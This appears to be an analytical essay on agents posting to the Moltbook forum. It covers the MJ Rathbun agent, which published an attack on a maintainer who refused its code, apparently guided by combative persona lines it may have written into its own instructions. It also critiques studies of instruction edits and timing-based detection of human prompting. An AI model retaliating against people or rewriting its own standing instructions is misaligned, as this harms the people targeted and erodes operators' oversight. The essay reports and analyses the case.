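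Before anyone had claimed the agent, Shambaugh considered two explanations in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. A person might have asked for the attack or written retaliation into the persona file. Or the attack might have come from a harmless file, such as one that added a description of a scientific coding specialist to OpenClaw's default lines about having opinions and being resourceful. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Willison (2026) described the agent as autonomous enough to respond with a blog post, but also noted that a person can easily prompt a bot to do this while staying in full control.

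A later instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that the agent was active on GitHub at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, but the operator could have ordered the post with a single message during those eight hours.

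The operator then came forward anonymously, in a statement that Shambaugh published and that appears in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, to set up its own scheduled reminders for nearly everything, and to blog frequently about its work. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. (The statement also contains the words "I did tell it what to say", but from the context a "not" is probably missing.)

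If this account is true, the agent woke because of reminders the operator had told it to create, and it returned to the matplotlib page because one of its routines was to check for replies. Because it had been told to blog often, a post of some kind was likely. But none of the instructions the operator disclosed mentioned Shambaugh or called for attacking anyone who refused the agent's code. On this account, the agent chose the target and the line of attack, and the persona file pushed it towards a fight. That file described the agent as "a scientific programming God" and included "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". It also included "Don't be an asshole", which would have supported a polite reply.

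It is unclear who wrote the combative lines. Some have spelling mistakes that suggest a person, while others look like a model's writing. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed, but said that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. The agent may therefore have written part of its own standing instructions, perhaps after reading other agents' posts. OpenClaw's default file included an invitation to make such edits.

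Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it or prompted it by hand in a chat. These odds seem about right, since the agent's later apology and the lack of further attacks make a deliberate campaign less likely. But the main witness is anonymous and has an obvious reason to play down their own part.

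A proper counterfactual test would replay the refusal many times, with this persona file and with the default one, and with and without the order to blog. That is no longer possible because the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable", according to the agent's GitHub profile as quoted by Slashdot. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so it isn't clear which model to test. A rough reconstruction from the published persona file and the public discussion could still show whether these texts tend to produce such attacks, but it could not rule out a private message prompting this one.

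### The agent that wrote about trust

The Moltbook account eudaemon_0 is a milder puzzle, which *Autoreflection* examines in detail. The agent's job was to build a security tool for its owner that other agents could use, and most of its posts were about trust between agents. Software was clearly doing the posting, because the account sometimes sent two comments of about 700 characters within a thousandth of a second, but this timing doesn't show who chose the subject.

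There are at least three good explanations for the subject. The owner may have asked the agent to promote the tool, in which case a post such as "Your soul file deserves a lock" was partly an advertisement. A persona file may have made trust the agent's mission. In one post, eudaemon_0 mentioned having the "same identity file. same mission. same human." Or the agent may have had days of security work in its context and memory when it opened the forum. In that case, the owner influenced the topic without nudging the agent or giving it instructions about posting. The scheme would count the topic as self-initiated, but the agent would probably have chosen a different one after a month of working on recipes.

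Some of eudaemon_0's ideas came from someone else's assistant. On 29 January an agent called AI-Noon, which served a Muslim household in Singapore, explained isnad, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars check before they accept a saying of the Prophet. Within hours eudaemon_0 was using religious terms from AI-Noon's comments, and it soon applied isnad to deciding which skills to trust. Other agents picked up the idea and mentioned eudaemon_0 about 42 times as often as AI-Noon. Astral Codex Ten, describing what appears to be the same assistant, suggests that reminding a family to pray had put it into an Islamic frame of mind. One household's prayer reminders may therefore have influenced the subject of thousands of posts and comments by other people's agents.

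The clearest sign of an agent's own choice is a denial that eudaemon_0 published on 4 February, six minutes after an agent called SHAKEAI falsely announced that eudaemon_0 had merged with SHAKEAI's project. Nobody could have written that denial into a standing instruction in advance. The owner might have noticed the false claim and sent a nudge, but six minutes left little time for that. The denial appeared in a bulletin that eudaemon_0 was already publishing regularly, so the agent was probably posting on a routine that evening and wrote the denial in response to the false claim.

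### Can a configured agent choose?

Knostic writes of agents, "The personality is not emergent. It is configured." If the same reasoning applies to actions, no post is the agent's own, because people wrote the persona file, the checklists and the software, and a company trained the model. On this view, even when an owner lets the agent decide what to do, that permission is part of the configuration.

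The opposing view is that owners' written instructions leave much of an agent's behaviour open. According to Fortune, owners typically gave their agents simple personality traits. A few traits can't determine how an agent will answer a thread that doesn't exist yet. *When Agents Talk* calls the agents directed personas, but it also concludes that their behaviour "cannot be reduced to simple human activity", because they respond to one another and can produce results that no single person controls.

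Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether the operator of MJ Rathbun sent a message during those eight hours, and whether a person or the agent wrote "Don't stand down". The claim that people wrote every file is wrong for most assistants, which write their own daily notes and may edit their persona. The two sides would also predict different results if somebody ran the same files a hundred times. If configuration determines nearly everything, the posts should be much the same, even with a different model. The Columbia experiment is some evidence against that, because agents with the same persona file but different models wrote quite differently.

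The rest of the dispute is about what "own" means, which no experiment will settle. On one reading, an act is the agent's own only if its causes began with the agent. No assistant meets that standard. Neither does an employee who writes a company blog under a job description and style guide from the boss, yet we still say the employee chose the topic. *Autoreflection* rejects this requirement for the property it studies, which an agent can have even if humans are part of its causal history.

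Under a useful standard, an act is the agent's own if the instructions left several options open and the agent's selection depended, in a way that makes sense, on what it had read. Without the second condition, the standard would be too loose, because a script that picks topics with a random number would qualify. eudaemon_0's denial meets both conditions, and so does the attack on Shambaugh if the operator's account is true. The standard doesn't require that the agent was conscious or felt insulted.

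The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* notes that a supposed agent could be genuine, hijacked, scripted by a human or simply a human. It makes sense to divide a post between instructions, nudges and choices only if the agent is genuine and under its owner's control.

### Who is responsible is a different question

Arguments about who caused a post often turn into arguments about blame. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* calls what happened to Shambaugh "agentic cyberbullying", while Gizmodo objects in its headline to saying that the agent cyberbullied anyone. In both accounts, the post existed and attacked him.

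An owner can be responsible for a post they neither ordered nor expected. MJ Rathbun's operator gave a combative agent a public blog, told it not to ask before responding, and left it running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology, which begins with "If". The operator is at fault for all of this whether or not they chose the target. An owner can also help cause posts without being responsible for them. The household in Singapore helped cause many posts about isnad, but it would be absurd to hold it answerable for what strangers' agents wrote.

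In a GitHub comment, the agent argued against blaming the operator, asking what an operator can do to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. The operator could also switch it off, and eventually did.

Shambaugh thinks how autonomous an agent was matters little to the people it harms, since an agent is dangerous whether it attacks on command or unprompted. He wants rules that make agents identifiable and their operators liable. A reader replied under one of his posts that it matters a great deal who was behind the attack, because people can pass off deliberate abuse as a machine's mistake. A victim needs a correction either way, but an owner who ordered an attack deserves more blame than one who failed to supervise an agent. If owners could escape liability by blaming the agent, they would also have a good reason to keep no records of what they had told it.

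## What happened when the forum changed its instructions?

Moltbook's operators made six edits in about five weeks to the instruction files that visiting assistants followed. *Form Without Function*, by researchers based mainly at the University of Passau, compared activity on the forum before and after each edit. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes an instruction and keeps everything else the same, but nobody has run such an experiment on Moltbook as a whole.

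### The six edits

The researchers used 41 archived copies of the files to date the edits. They then compared the seven days before each edit with the seven days after it, using a collection of 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. They had only four days of data after the last edit.

| Date in 2026 | Edit | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | Comment activity | No visible change | No visible change |
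| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes in place of every four hours | Median wait for a post's first comment | 36 seconds | 51 seconds |
| 8 February | Limits on an account's first 24 hours | Posts and comments on the first day | 32.9 | 4.0 (−88%) |
| 14 February | Rule against cryptocurrency promotion in m/general | Cryptocurrency posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 (−83%) |
| 25 February | Puzzle for new posts, and looser advice on following accounts | All posts per day | 12,176 | 31,629 (+160%) |
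| About 1 March | Shorter checklist, with advice not to post just because time had passed | All posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 (−48%) |

The researchers conclude that hard limits and explicit steps change what assistants do, while general advice does not. Their main example is upvoting. Moltbook's skill.md recommended it from early on, yet 97.3% of comments never received an upvote. The share of comments with an upvote rose after the March checklist included an instruction to upvote anything the assistant genuinely enjoyed.

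They also distinguish instruction-driven behaviour from model-driven behaviour. Posting volume, comment rates, spam and upvoting count as instruction-driven because they changed when the files did. The agents kept their agreeable tone, uniform vocabulary and near-identical self-descriptions through all six edits, so these are classed as model-driven. They argue that Moltbook could fix instruction-driven behaviour by editing a file, but that changing the rest would take different models.

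The general idea fits how the software works. An assistant fetches the checklist at every visit, but it may open skill.md only when it joins or when a new version comes out. Advice in a file the assistant isn't reading can't influence it, however the advice is worded. But the before-and-after figures support the idea much less than they seem to.

### What else happened in February

Moltbook gave the new files to every assistant at once, so there was no control group. The researchers could only compare each week with an earlier one, and few weeks that month were alike.

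The site went offline around the beginning of February and reset every agent's key. On 5 February a few accounts flooded it with comments. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four of them wrote 32% of all the comments collected up to that point, nearly all on that one day. A wave of cryptocurrency minting followed. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) counted 371,221 posts on 9 February, 96% of them minting or related token commands. That day, 73,750 accounts posted for the first time.

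The comparison weeks also overlap. The week after the 8 February limits is almost the same as the week before the cryptocurrency rule, so the minting wave counts as "after" for one edit and "before" for the other. The surge in posts that followed the 25 February edit is likewise the baseline for the March redesign.

After the forum's instructions shortened the visiting interval, first comments arrived later and the share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%, even though an assistant that adopted the new interval would have visited up to eight times as often. The researchers say posts multiplied faster than the commenters could keep up, which is probably right. But the minting wave explains the extra posts better than the shorter interval does. Ayan found that 8.2% of minting posts received a comment, compared with 61.3% of conversational ones.

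Moltbook's operators could have run a proper test by serving the old checklist to a random half of visitors for a week. Outsiders can still learn something useful from the public data by removing the minting posts and comparing the same accounts before and after each date.

### Limits on comments and new accounts

First-day activity fell by 88%, the largest effect in the table, and almost all of the fall was in comments. New accounts averaged about 29 comments on their first day before 8 February and about 0.4 afterwards, while their average number of posts fell only from 3.78 to 3.57.

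The new limit allowed 20 comments, so an account that would have written five could still do so. The limit therefore can't explain why the average fell below one, but a change in who was joining could. In Ayan's data, 64% of the accounts that ever posted published only token commands, and such accounts have little reason to comment.

The earlier average may have been unusual too. Twenty-nine comments for each of 24,478 new accounts comes to roughly 713,000 comments, and a handful of accounts could have written most of them. The two most active accounts in the Passau collection each produced more than 940,000 posts and comments. If either joined that week and did most of its commenting on the first day, it could account for the whole average. A median would have been much less sensitive to such accounts than a mean.

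The average of 3.57 posts is also odd, because it could not have exceeded three if the server had stopped every new account at three posts. Some accounts evidently got around the limit, or it didn't apply to them. Moltbook may have counted the 24 hours from registration, while the researchers counted from an account's first appearance in their data. In that case, the limit would no longer have applied to an account that registered in January and stayed silent until 10 February.

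The forum did not fully enforce its January comment limit. An account called EnronEnjoyer wrote most of its 46,074 comments on 5 February, five days after the limit of 100 a day appeared in skill.md. Li also describes an account that typically commented every three seconds, although the file required a gap of 20 seconds. So we can't assume that the server enforced a limit just because skill.md included it.

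Even if a posting limit worked perfectly, that would not show that assistants obeyed it, because the forum could have blocked their extra posts. An assistant that reads the rule and stops after three posts looks the same on the forum as one that ignores the rule, posts three times and has its next ten attempts refused. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* describes a small example from the Columbia experiment, where some sessions ran into the API's limits and the researchers restarted them by hand. Those agents had not decided to post less. Moltbook's own records of refused requests could show which assistants stopped by themselves and which were blocked, but this can't be determined from the public posts.

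### The cryptocurrency rule

The rule of 14 February was a sentence in skill.md, so a large effect would be good evidence that assistants follow written rules. The number of cryptocurrency posts per day in m/general fell by 83%, but other posts fell nearly as much, so cryptocurrency's share only fell from 40.5% to 35.7%.

Those shares imply that posts in m/general fell 80%, from about 59,400 a day to about 11,700. If cryptocurrency posts had fallen at the same rate, there would have been about 4,730 a day, but there were 4,167. Cryptocurrency posts fell by nearly 20,000 a day in total, and on this comparison the rule explains about 560 of that.

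The rule may have had a slower effect. In the week before 25 February, the cryptocurrency share was down to 15.1%. But the wave of minting was also dying down, and each token had a supply cap, so a script had less to gain once others had claimed most of the tokens. The following week the share jumped to 53.1%, though none of the documented edits had withdrawn the rule.

Minting was hard to control through skill.md because Moltbook hadn't written the instructions that agents followed to do it. According to Ayan, outside developers adapted the minting scheme from one used with Bitcoin. Agents' operators then gave their agents standing instructions to take part. Token commands made up 62.8% of all posts in the forum's first two months, and a script can publish them without reading any of Moltbook's files.

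The edit of 25 February is even harder to interpret, because it both introduced the puzzle and relaxed the advice on following accounts. *Form Without Function* suggests that looser following gave marginal content more reach, but it's hard to see why following more accounts would make anyone mint tokens.

Judging by the verification records, much of the surge probably came from simple scripts that could not solve the verification puzzle. Posts that had passed the check rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day. Posts still waiting for a correct answer rose from about 3,500 to 21,100 a day, which accounts for about nine in ten of the additional posts. An assistant with a language model could usually solve the puzzle, but a simple script would leave its posts pending and hidden from the site's readers.

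In the same records, 10.9% of posts from the week before the edit already had the status "failed". Some kind of check was apparently running before the puzzle appeared in the archived file, so a file's date may not show when the server changed.

### The March redesign

The researchers attribute the 48% fall in posts directly to the new line against posting just because time had passed. They group this line with the hard limits, as something that suppresses volume. But it is advice, because the model has to judge whether it has a better reason to post, and the server doesn't block any posts. If the line did halve posting, it would be the best evidence on Moltbook that advice works when the assistant reads it at every visit. The January comment limit, nominally a hard limit, had no visible effect. The researchers seem to have separated limits from advice partly by which edits appeared to work.

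The advice probably did not halve posting. The drop was measured from the surge after 25 February, and the new average of 17,616 posts a day was 45% higher than before that surge. The researchers also split the data at 5 March, when the new checklist first appears in the archive. If Moltbook published it on 1 March, the "before" average includes four days under the new instructions.

Later data don't suggest a lasting collapse. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) covers posts until 14 April and reports a median of 20,421 a day for March and April. Its collector worked differently, so the totals aren't strictly comparable, but daily volume in the months after the February peak mostly lay between 12,000 and 35,000. Compared with that range, volume looks unusually high just before the redesign and ordinary after it.

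A minting script doesn't fetch the checklist, so if the checklist's advice were the main cause of the decline, we'd expect ordinary posts to fall faster and cryptocurrency's share to grow. Instead, in m/general, cryptocurrency posts fell faster than the rest, and their share dropped from 55.2% to 48.4%.

The redesign also told assistants to make answering replies to their own posts their top priority. This was as explicit as any instruction in the six edits, but it had almost no visible effect. Posters took part in 13.1% of the threads under their own posts before the change and 12.7% after it. The researchers suggest that four days was too short, but that should be enough for an assistant that fetches the checklist several times a day. More likely, many posters were scripts or abandoned installations that no longer fetched anything. The instruction may have worked on assistants that were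 still visiting without changing the overall figure.

The evidence on upvoting is also thin. The new instruction covered both comments and posts. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%.

### Instructions or the model?

The researchers classify a behaviour as model-driven if it stayed the same through all six edits. But none of the edits asked assistants to change their tone, vocabulary or self-description, so those would have stayed the same whatever their cause.

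When the Columbia researchers gave agents new persona files, the agents' style changed considerably. So some of the behavior that *Form Without Function* attributes to the model may come from the owner's files, or from default files that nobody edited. A more accurate label for that behavior would be "not driven by these six edits".

The paper gives conflicting explanations for agents' absence from their own threads. Its results section attributes the absence to the model, because it persisted after the instructions changed. Its discussion attributes it to the instructions, because the checklist had lacked a step for checking replies. We can't settle this with the March data, because the absence continued after the step was added, but possibly only because the agents that started the threads were no longer active.

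Posting volume is the clearest instruction-driven behaviour in the paper, but it probably depends on the model too. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) measured how often models took no action when given material from public forums, including Moltbook. With material from Moltbook's submolt on AI, Claude Opus 4.7 took no action in 42.7% of cases and OpenAI's Codex in 0.4%. For m/todayilearned, the figures were 87.5% and 3.2%. The experiment didn't measure live posting, but it suggests that if a checklist leaves posting optional, one model could post steadily and another very little.

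### Did assistants write about the suggested topics?

The early skill.md also contained ideas for posts. An assistant could share something it had helped its human with that day, ask for advice on a tricky problem, or start a discussion about life as an agent. Li searched 226,938 posts from the forum's first two weeks for phrases that matched these suggestions.

| Suggested topic | Examples of phrases that counted | Share of posts |
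|---|---|---|
| Life as an AI or agent | "agent life", "being an AI" | 1.37% |
| A tricky problem | "stuck on", "need advice" | 0.76% |
| Helping a human | "helped my human", "my human asked" | 0.33% |
| Total | | 2.46% |

The total is surprisingly low, given that every properly enrolled assistant had downloaded the file. But counting phrases is a crude way to measure the file's influence. The count would miss an assistant that followed the suggestion by writing "I sorted out Anna's tax return today", and it would include one that wrote "stuck on a bug" without ever having read the file.

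A broader definition gives much larger numbers. When Ayan grouped 815,735 conversational posts by topic, 7.4% were about consciousness, identity and memory, and 29.2% were about AI, agents and their tools. Skill.md surely influenced some of these posts, but assistants also had many other reasons to write about these topics, including the default persona file and their daily work. More than a third of the posts were spread across many smaller topics, including food, religion, sports and quantum physics. One post praised good bread, olive oil and salt, which was unlike anything Moltbook had suggested.

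The suggestions may also have influenced assistants indirectly. Posts that matched them averaged 38 upvotes, while the others averaged about eight. If popular posts appeared higher in the feed, the suggested topics would have made up a larger share of what visiting assistants saw than of all posts.

Li's other piece of evidence is the phrase "my human", which appeared in 17.2% of posts before the outage and 4.4% after it. Li attributes the phrase to skill.md and its decline to a temporary disruption of the site's suggestions. This explanation is weak because the file was available again once the site returned, and none of the edits in the Passau study removed the suggestion. OpenClaw's January heartbeat prompt also contained "your human", so assistants had another source for the expression that the outage did not affect.

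A change in who was posting is a better explanation. By Li's count, casual social posts fell by 59.8% after the outage, while promotional posts rose from 20.1% to 28.0% of the total. All six themes that Li tracked became less common, from talk of secret languages (down by about a third) to anti-human manifestos (down by 86%). A general change in the mix of posts would produce these declines even if the instructions had stayed the same. The times Li gives for the outage also add up to about 68 hours, not the stated 44, so the boundary between the two periods is uncertain.

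### Why files can set the amount and place but few topics

The number of posts an assistant makes is roughly its number of visits multiplied by its chance of posting on each visit. Moltbook's files affect the number of visits through the visiting interval, and the chance of posting through prompts to post or hold back. The model and the owner's settings also raise or lower the number of posts.

Where agents post is even easier to influence. A request to publish a post must name a submolt, and Moltbook's sample requests all used m/general. *Form Without Function* puts m/general's share of the forum at 63%, which would fall to about 38% without cryptocurrency posts. The paper's own estimate is about 23%, because it removes those posts from m/general but not from the total. In Ayan's larger collection, m/general held roughly 58% of all conversational posts. The sample code could easily explain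 much of m/general's share, but nobody can tell from the archive because Moltbook never tried a different name in the sample.

A sample can supply "general" as the submolt, but the model still has to write the title and text, and it draws on whatever else is in its context. For example, two assistants might follow the same forum checklist, one working for a baker and the other for a tax adviser. If each considers posting once a day and copies the submolt from the sample, each might have five posts in m/general after a week. The baker's would be about lost refunds and late flour deliveries, and the adviser's about receipts and deadlines. The forum's files would explain nearly everything about how many posts there were and where they went, but almost nothing about their topics.

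## Can posting times show whether a person prompted a post?

Moltbook's instruction files are public, but an owner's private messages to an assistant are not. The archive by Gautam and colleagues includes each post's author, text, score and time of creation, but not what triggered it. In February 2026, Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to detect owners' involvement from posting times alone.

### How the method works

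An assistant's heartbeat wakes it at set intervals, so Li expected an unprompted assistant to post at fairly even intervals. People send messages whenever they like, so their prompts should make the intervals less even.

Li measured how regularly an account posted with the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. Dividing by the average makes an account that posts hourly comparable with one that posts daily.

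Suppose two accounts each publish five posts in 16 hours. The first has gaps of 3.5, 4, 4 and 4.5 hours between posts. Their average is 4 hours and their standard deviation is about 0.35 hours, so the CoV is 0.09. The second has gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. Their average is also 4 hours, but their standard deviation is about 5.8 hours, so the CoV is 1.44. Li would interpret this as the first account running by itself and a person prompting the second.

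Li left out comments, because an assistant may write them in reaction to other agents, and ignored gaps of less than a second, which probably came from duplicate posts. Li scored only accounts with at least five posts, which made up 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts in Li's collection from the forum's first two weeks.

| CoV | Li's reading | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Autonomous | 584 | 5.9% |
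| 0.3 to 0.5 | Autonomous | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Human-influenced | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Human-influenced | 1,665 | 16.9% |

In total, 15.3% of the scored accounts counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced.

### Who started the viral themes?

Li then searched for the first post on each of six themes that had made Moltbook famous and looked up the score of the account that posted it. One theme was Crustafarianism, a joke religion about lobsters and molting.

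| Theme | First match (UTC) | First poster's CoV | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 28 January, 19:25 | Above 1.0 | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | 29 January, 00:42 | Above 1.0 | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | 29 January, 20:40 | Above 1.0 | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | 30 January, 01:01 | 0.88 | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Not given | Too few posts | Suggested by Moltbook |
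| Secret languages | Not given | Too few posts | Mixed |

Li emphasises that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account. But only four of the first posters had a score, and autonomous accounts were rare. If we picked four scored accounts at random, there would be a 51% chance that none scored below 0.5, so the result is about what we'd expect by chance.

A score also describes an account's whole posting history, so it can't show whether a person prompted a particular post. The founder of Crustafarianism could have written the founding post during a heartbeat and received all its prompts later, or it could have been prompted to write the founding post and written its later posts during heartbeats.

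The verdict on hostility to humans isn't based on posting times. Li classed that theme as "mixed" in the first version, dated 7 February. In the 12 February version, Li added a rule that a theme was human-seeded if its share of posts fell by more than half after the site's outage. The share for "my human" fell by nearly three quarters, but Li exempted that theme because the phrase appeared in Moltbook's skill.md.

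Which post counts as the first also depends on the search terms. The terms for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. A little over an hour later, an agent called Dominus asked whether it was experiencing something or just executing instructions. *Autoreflection* treats Dominus's post as the first on Moltbook in which an agent accurately described its own workings. On the same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. If we trace the theme to Dominus, it began with an account that software was clearly operating.

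Li also relies on style, arguing that the consciousness post was too sophisticated for "an untrained system" and that the absurdity of the Crustafarian post suggested a human author. But the models behind these agents are trained on enormous amounts of human writing and can easily invent a silly lobster religion.

### Irregular posting with nobody involved

Two calculations test whether uneven gaps really point to a person. Both are original here and don't come from Li.

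The first concerns an agent that wakes at perfectly even intervals but doesn't always post. Suppose it posts with probability *p* at each wake-up, regardless of what it did before. The number of wake-ups from one post to the next then has an average of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*. Dividing the second by the first gives

CoV = √(1 − *p*).

The length of the interval cancels out, so the result is the same for a 30-minute heartbeat and a four-hour one.

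| The agent posts at | CoV | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Every wake-up | 0 | Autonomous |
| 9 in 10 wake-ups | 0.32 | Autonomous |
| 3 in 4 | 0.50 | On the boundary |
| 1 in 2 | 0.71 | Unclear |
| 1 in 10 | 0.95 | Unclear |

An unattended agent therefore has to post at more than three quarters of its wake-ups to count as autonomous. One that posts selectively will usually end up in the unclear group, even though its heartbeat always runs on schedule.

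This formula never gives a score above 1, so it can't explain the human-influenced group, but the second calculation can. Suppose an owner once scheduled posts for 8:00, 8:30 and 9:00, morning and evening, and hasn't touched the assistant since. The gaps between posts repeat as 30, 30 and 660 minutes. Their average is 240 minutes and their standard deviation is about 297, so the CoV is 1.24. Li's method would class this assistant as human-influenced even though it posts on a fixed schedule. Changing to the shorter visiting interval on 5 February could also have made an assistant look irregular, because Li's two weeks included both schedules.

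*Form Without Function* has evidence that this happens. The Passau researchers took the 100 most active agents that were still running near the end of their crawl and calculated CoVs from their posts and comments together. Ninety-nine were irregular, which in that paper means a CoV of at least 0.7. Their median gaps were under four minutes, and 26.1% of gaps were shorter than a second. The agents posted and commented in rapid bursts separated by silence, as a script does when it sends a batch of requests, which is too fast for an owner to have typed a prompt for each action.

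The comparison isn't exact, since Li excluded comments and gaps of under a second, and some of these agents might have scored lower under Li's rules. But the agents do show that irregular timing doesn't prove a person was involved. Luo and colleagues removed the most irregular fifth of accounts as a check for human control, and many of those accounts may have been run by software.

The Passau researchers also say that an agent that watches a busy feed and decides separately about each post it reads would act at random times, regardless of when it last acted. The gaps between such actions have a CoV of exactly 1, which is where Li's human-influenced group begins.

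Regular timing can be just as misleading. In the earlier example of the baker, the owner suggested the refund story in the evening and the assistant posted it at 3:30, during an ordinary heartbeat, so the suggestion determined the topic without changing the timing. If an owner schedules an advertisement for nine o'clock every morning, the posts score zero, meaning perfectly regular timing, even though the assistant chose neither the time nor the subject.

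Li's autonomous group doesn't look much like a group of ordinary assistants, either. Its members typically published 11.3 posts a day. Moltbook's original checklist had assistants visit about five times a day and consider a new post once 24 hours had passed. An assistant that followed the checklist closely might well have posted at regular intervals, but only about once a day. A script on a timer better explains many of these accounts. Accounts that Li classed as autonomous also published 64% of one group of posts about minting a token called CLAW.

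Missing data also make a regular account look less regular. If a collector saves each post from a perfectly regular account with probability *p*, the saved posts have a CoV of √(1 − *p*), by the same reasoning as before. A timer script that lost half its posts would go from 0 to 0.71. Li describes the collection of posts as exhaustive, but it contains 226,938 posts for two weeks, while Gautam and colleagues report 371,085 for 9 February alone. Moltbook later deleted most posts from that day, which would distort the gaps between posts in the same way.

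### The outage as a test

Li looked for independent confirmation of the method in the early February outage, when Moltbook's operators reset every agent's key after the database leak. According to Reworked's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"*, Schlicht and Wiz secured the database within hours of the disclosure.

Li found that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of accounts overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first and that the CoV therefore measures some aspect of human involvement.

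The reset makes this hard to interpret because every assistant needed a new key, whether or not its owner ever told it what to post. An early return suggests that the owner was paying attention or that the software could fetch a new key by itself. An owner could also have restored the key and then let the assistant post on its heartbeat, without prompting it.

In a separate analysis of three-day periods, Li found that the share of autonomous accounts rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% just after it. Li's explanation is that scheduled agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before their owners did. This contradicts the explanation in the first analysis that the reset delayed those agents.

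The comparison figure is also out of date. In the 7 February version, 36.8% of scored accounts had a CoV above 1.0, which fits the 36.9% in the outage test. In the 12 February version, after Li had changed the scoring and added more days, the share was 54.8%, but the outage test's numbers did not change. The test therefore seems to validate the old classification, and nobody has published the result for the new one.

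The outage itself could have made accounts look irregular, which is a more basic problem. An assistant that posted every four hours for three days before a 44-hour shutdown and for seven days after it would have 60 gaps of four hours and one of 44, giving a CoV of 1.09. The single long gap would move it from the most autonomous class to the human-influenced one. Li describes removing very short gaps but not the one caused by the outage. Accounts that had posted before the outage and came back promptly would have had such a gap, so many of them may have been classed as human-operated simply because they returned. Accounts that first posted after the restart would not have been affected.

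A fairer test would score each account only on its posts from before the outage and then check which accounts returned. Few accounts would qualify, because the site had been open for less than four days when it went down.

Li says the site reopened on 3 February, which is probably a day too late. The shutdown began at 17:35 UTC on 31 January and would have lasted almost 44 hours if the site had reopened at 13:25 on 2 February. Li used the 3 February date to divide the data, so if the site reopened on the 2nd, the "first six hours" began a full day after agents could start returning.

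Other collections suggest that the site was not silent for nearly that long. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, examined an archive with no comments from 10:37 on 31 January to 04:20 on 2 February but 38,166 posts from the same period. About seven hours of that period fell before Li's shutdown, and even at the peak rate of 43,000 posts a day, those seven hours would account for only about 12,500 of the posts. Eziz thinks the comments are probably missing because of a fault in the archive, and Gautam and colleagues, who built it, confirm that they began collecting comments regularly only on 2 February.

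*MoltNet* (2026) lists four collections with data from both 1 and 2 February, and the Passau crawl shows a spike in activity around those dates. There is good evidence that Moltbook went offline and reset the keys, but much less evidence of an uninterrupted 44-hour break.

### Why the supporting evidence disappeared

The first version of Li's paper gave other evidence for the timing measure. The share of accounts whose owners had no followers on X rose from 18.3% among the most regular posters to 28.5% among the most irregular. A score for promotional and artificial-sounding content roughly doubled across the same range. Li argued that neither link would be expected if the timing measure had captured only random variation.

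In the second version, timing no longer had a statistically significant relationship with either content or ownership. Li now calls this independence informative because each measure captures a different side of human involvement. That may be true, but by the standard Li used in the first version, the lack of a relationship counts against the method. The content result might be due to a cruder measure, because Li had replaced a language model's judgements with keyword matching. The ownership categories appear unchanged, so a change in measurement probably doesn't explain the ownership result.

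The classification also changed a lot between versions. The first version required only three posts per account and classified 26.5% of accounts as autonomous, compared with 15.3% in the version five days later. Some of the drop is arithmetic, because an account with three posts has only two gaps, and with the formula used in the examples above, two gaps can never give a CoV higher than 1, however erratic the account is. With more posts over a longer period, an outage, a change of settings or a burst is more likely to raise the CoV.

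Li acknowledges the main weakness, which is that the study had no set of posts whose origin was known. Li also acknowledges working under extreme time pressure, relying heavily on AI tools and possibly leaving errors in the paper.

### Better tests, and the records they would need

Looking for the heartbeat across the whole forum doesn't help much. Eziz analysed 220,461 comments from 63.5 continuous hours to see whether they clustered at any point in a four-hour cycle. On a scale from 0 (no clustering) to 1 (all at the same point), the result was 0.03. The assistants may still have had heartbeats. Thousands of them started at different times, so even perfectly regular schedules would cancel out when combined.

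Eziz found that fewer than one comment in ten received a direct reply, but those replies typically came in about 4.5 seconds. An assistant that wakes every four hours would rarely be awake to reply that quickly. Much of this commenting probably came from programs that checked the site continuously, so a method based on the heartbeat would not work for them.

*Autoreflection* uses a narrower test, which divides the length of a comment by the time since the account's previous one. Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, a rate of about 1,400 characters a second. Nobody types that fast, so this is excellent evidence that software submitted the comment. A person could still have prompted it, because an owner could have sent one message asking for replies to a dozen threads. The test also can't identify human posters, because a slow comment may come from a person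 or from software.

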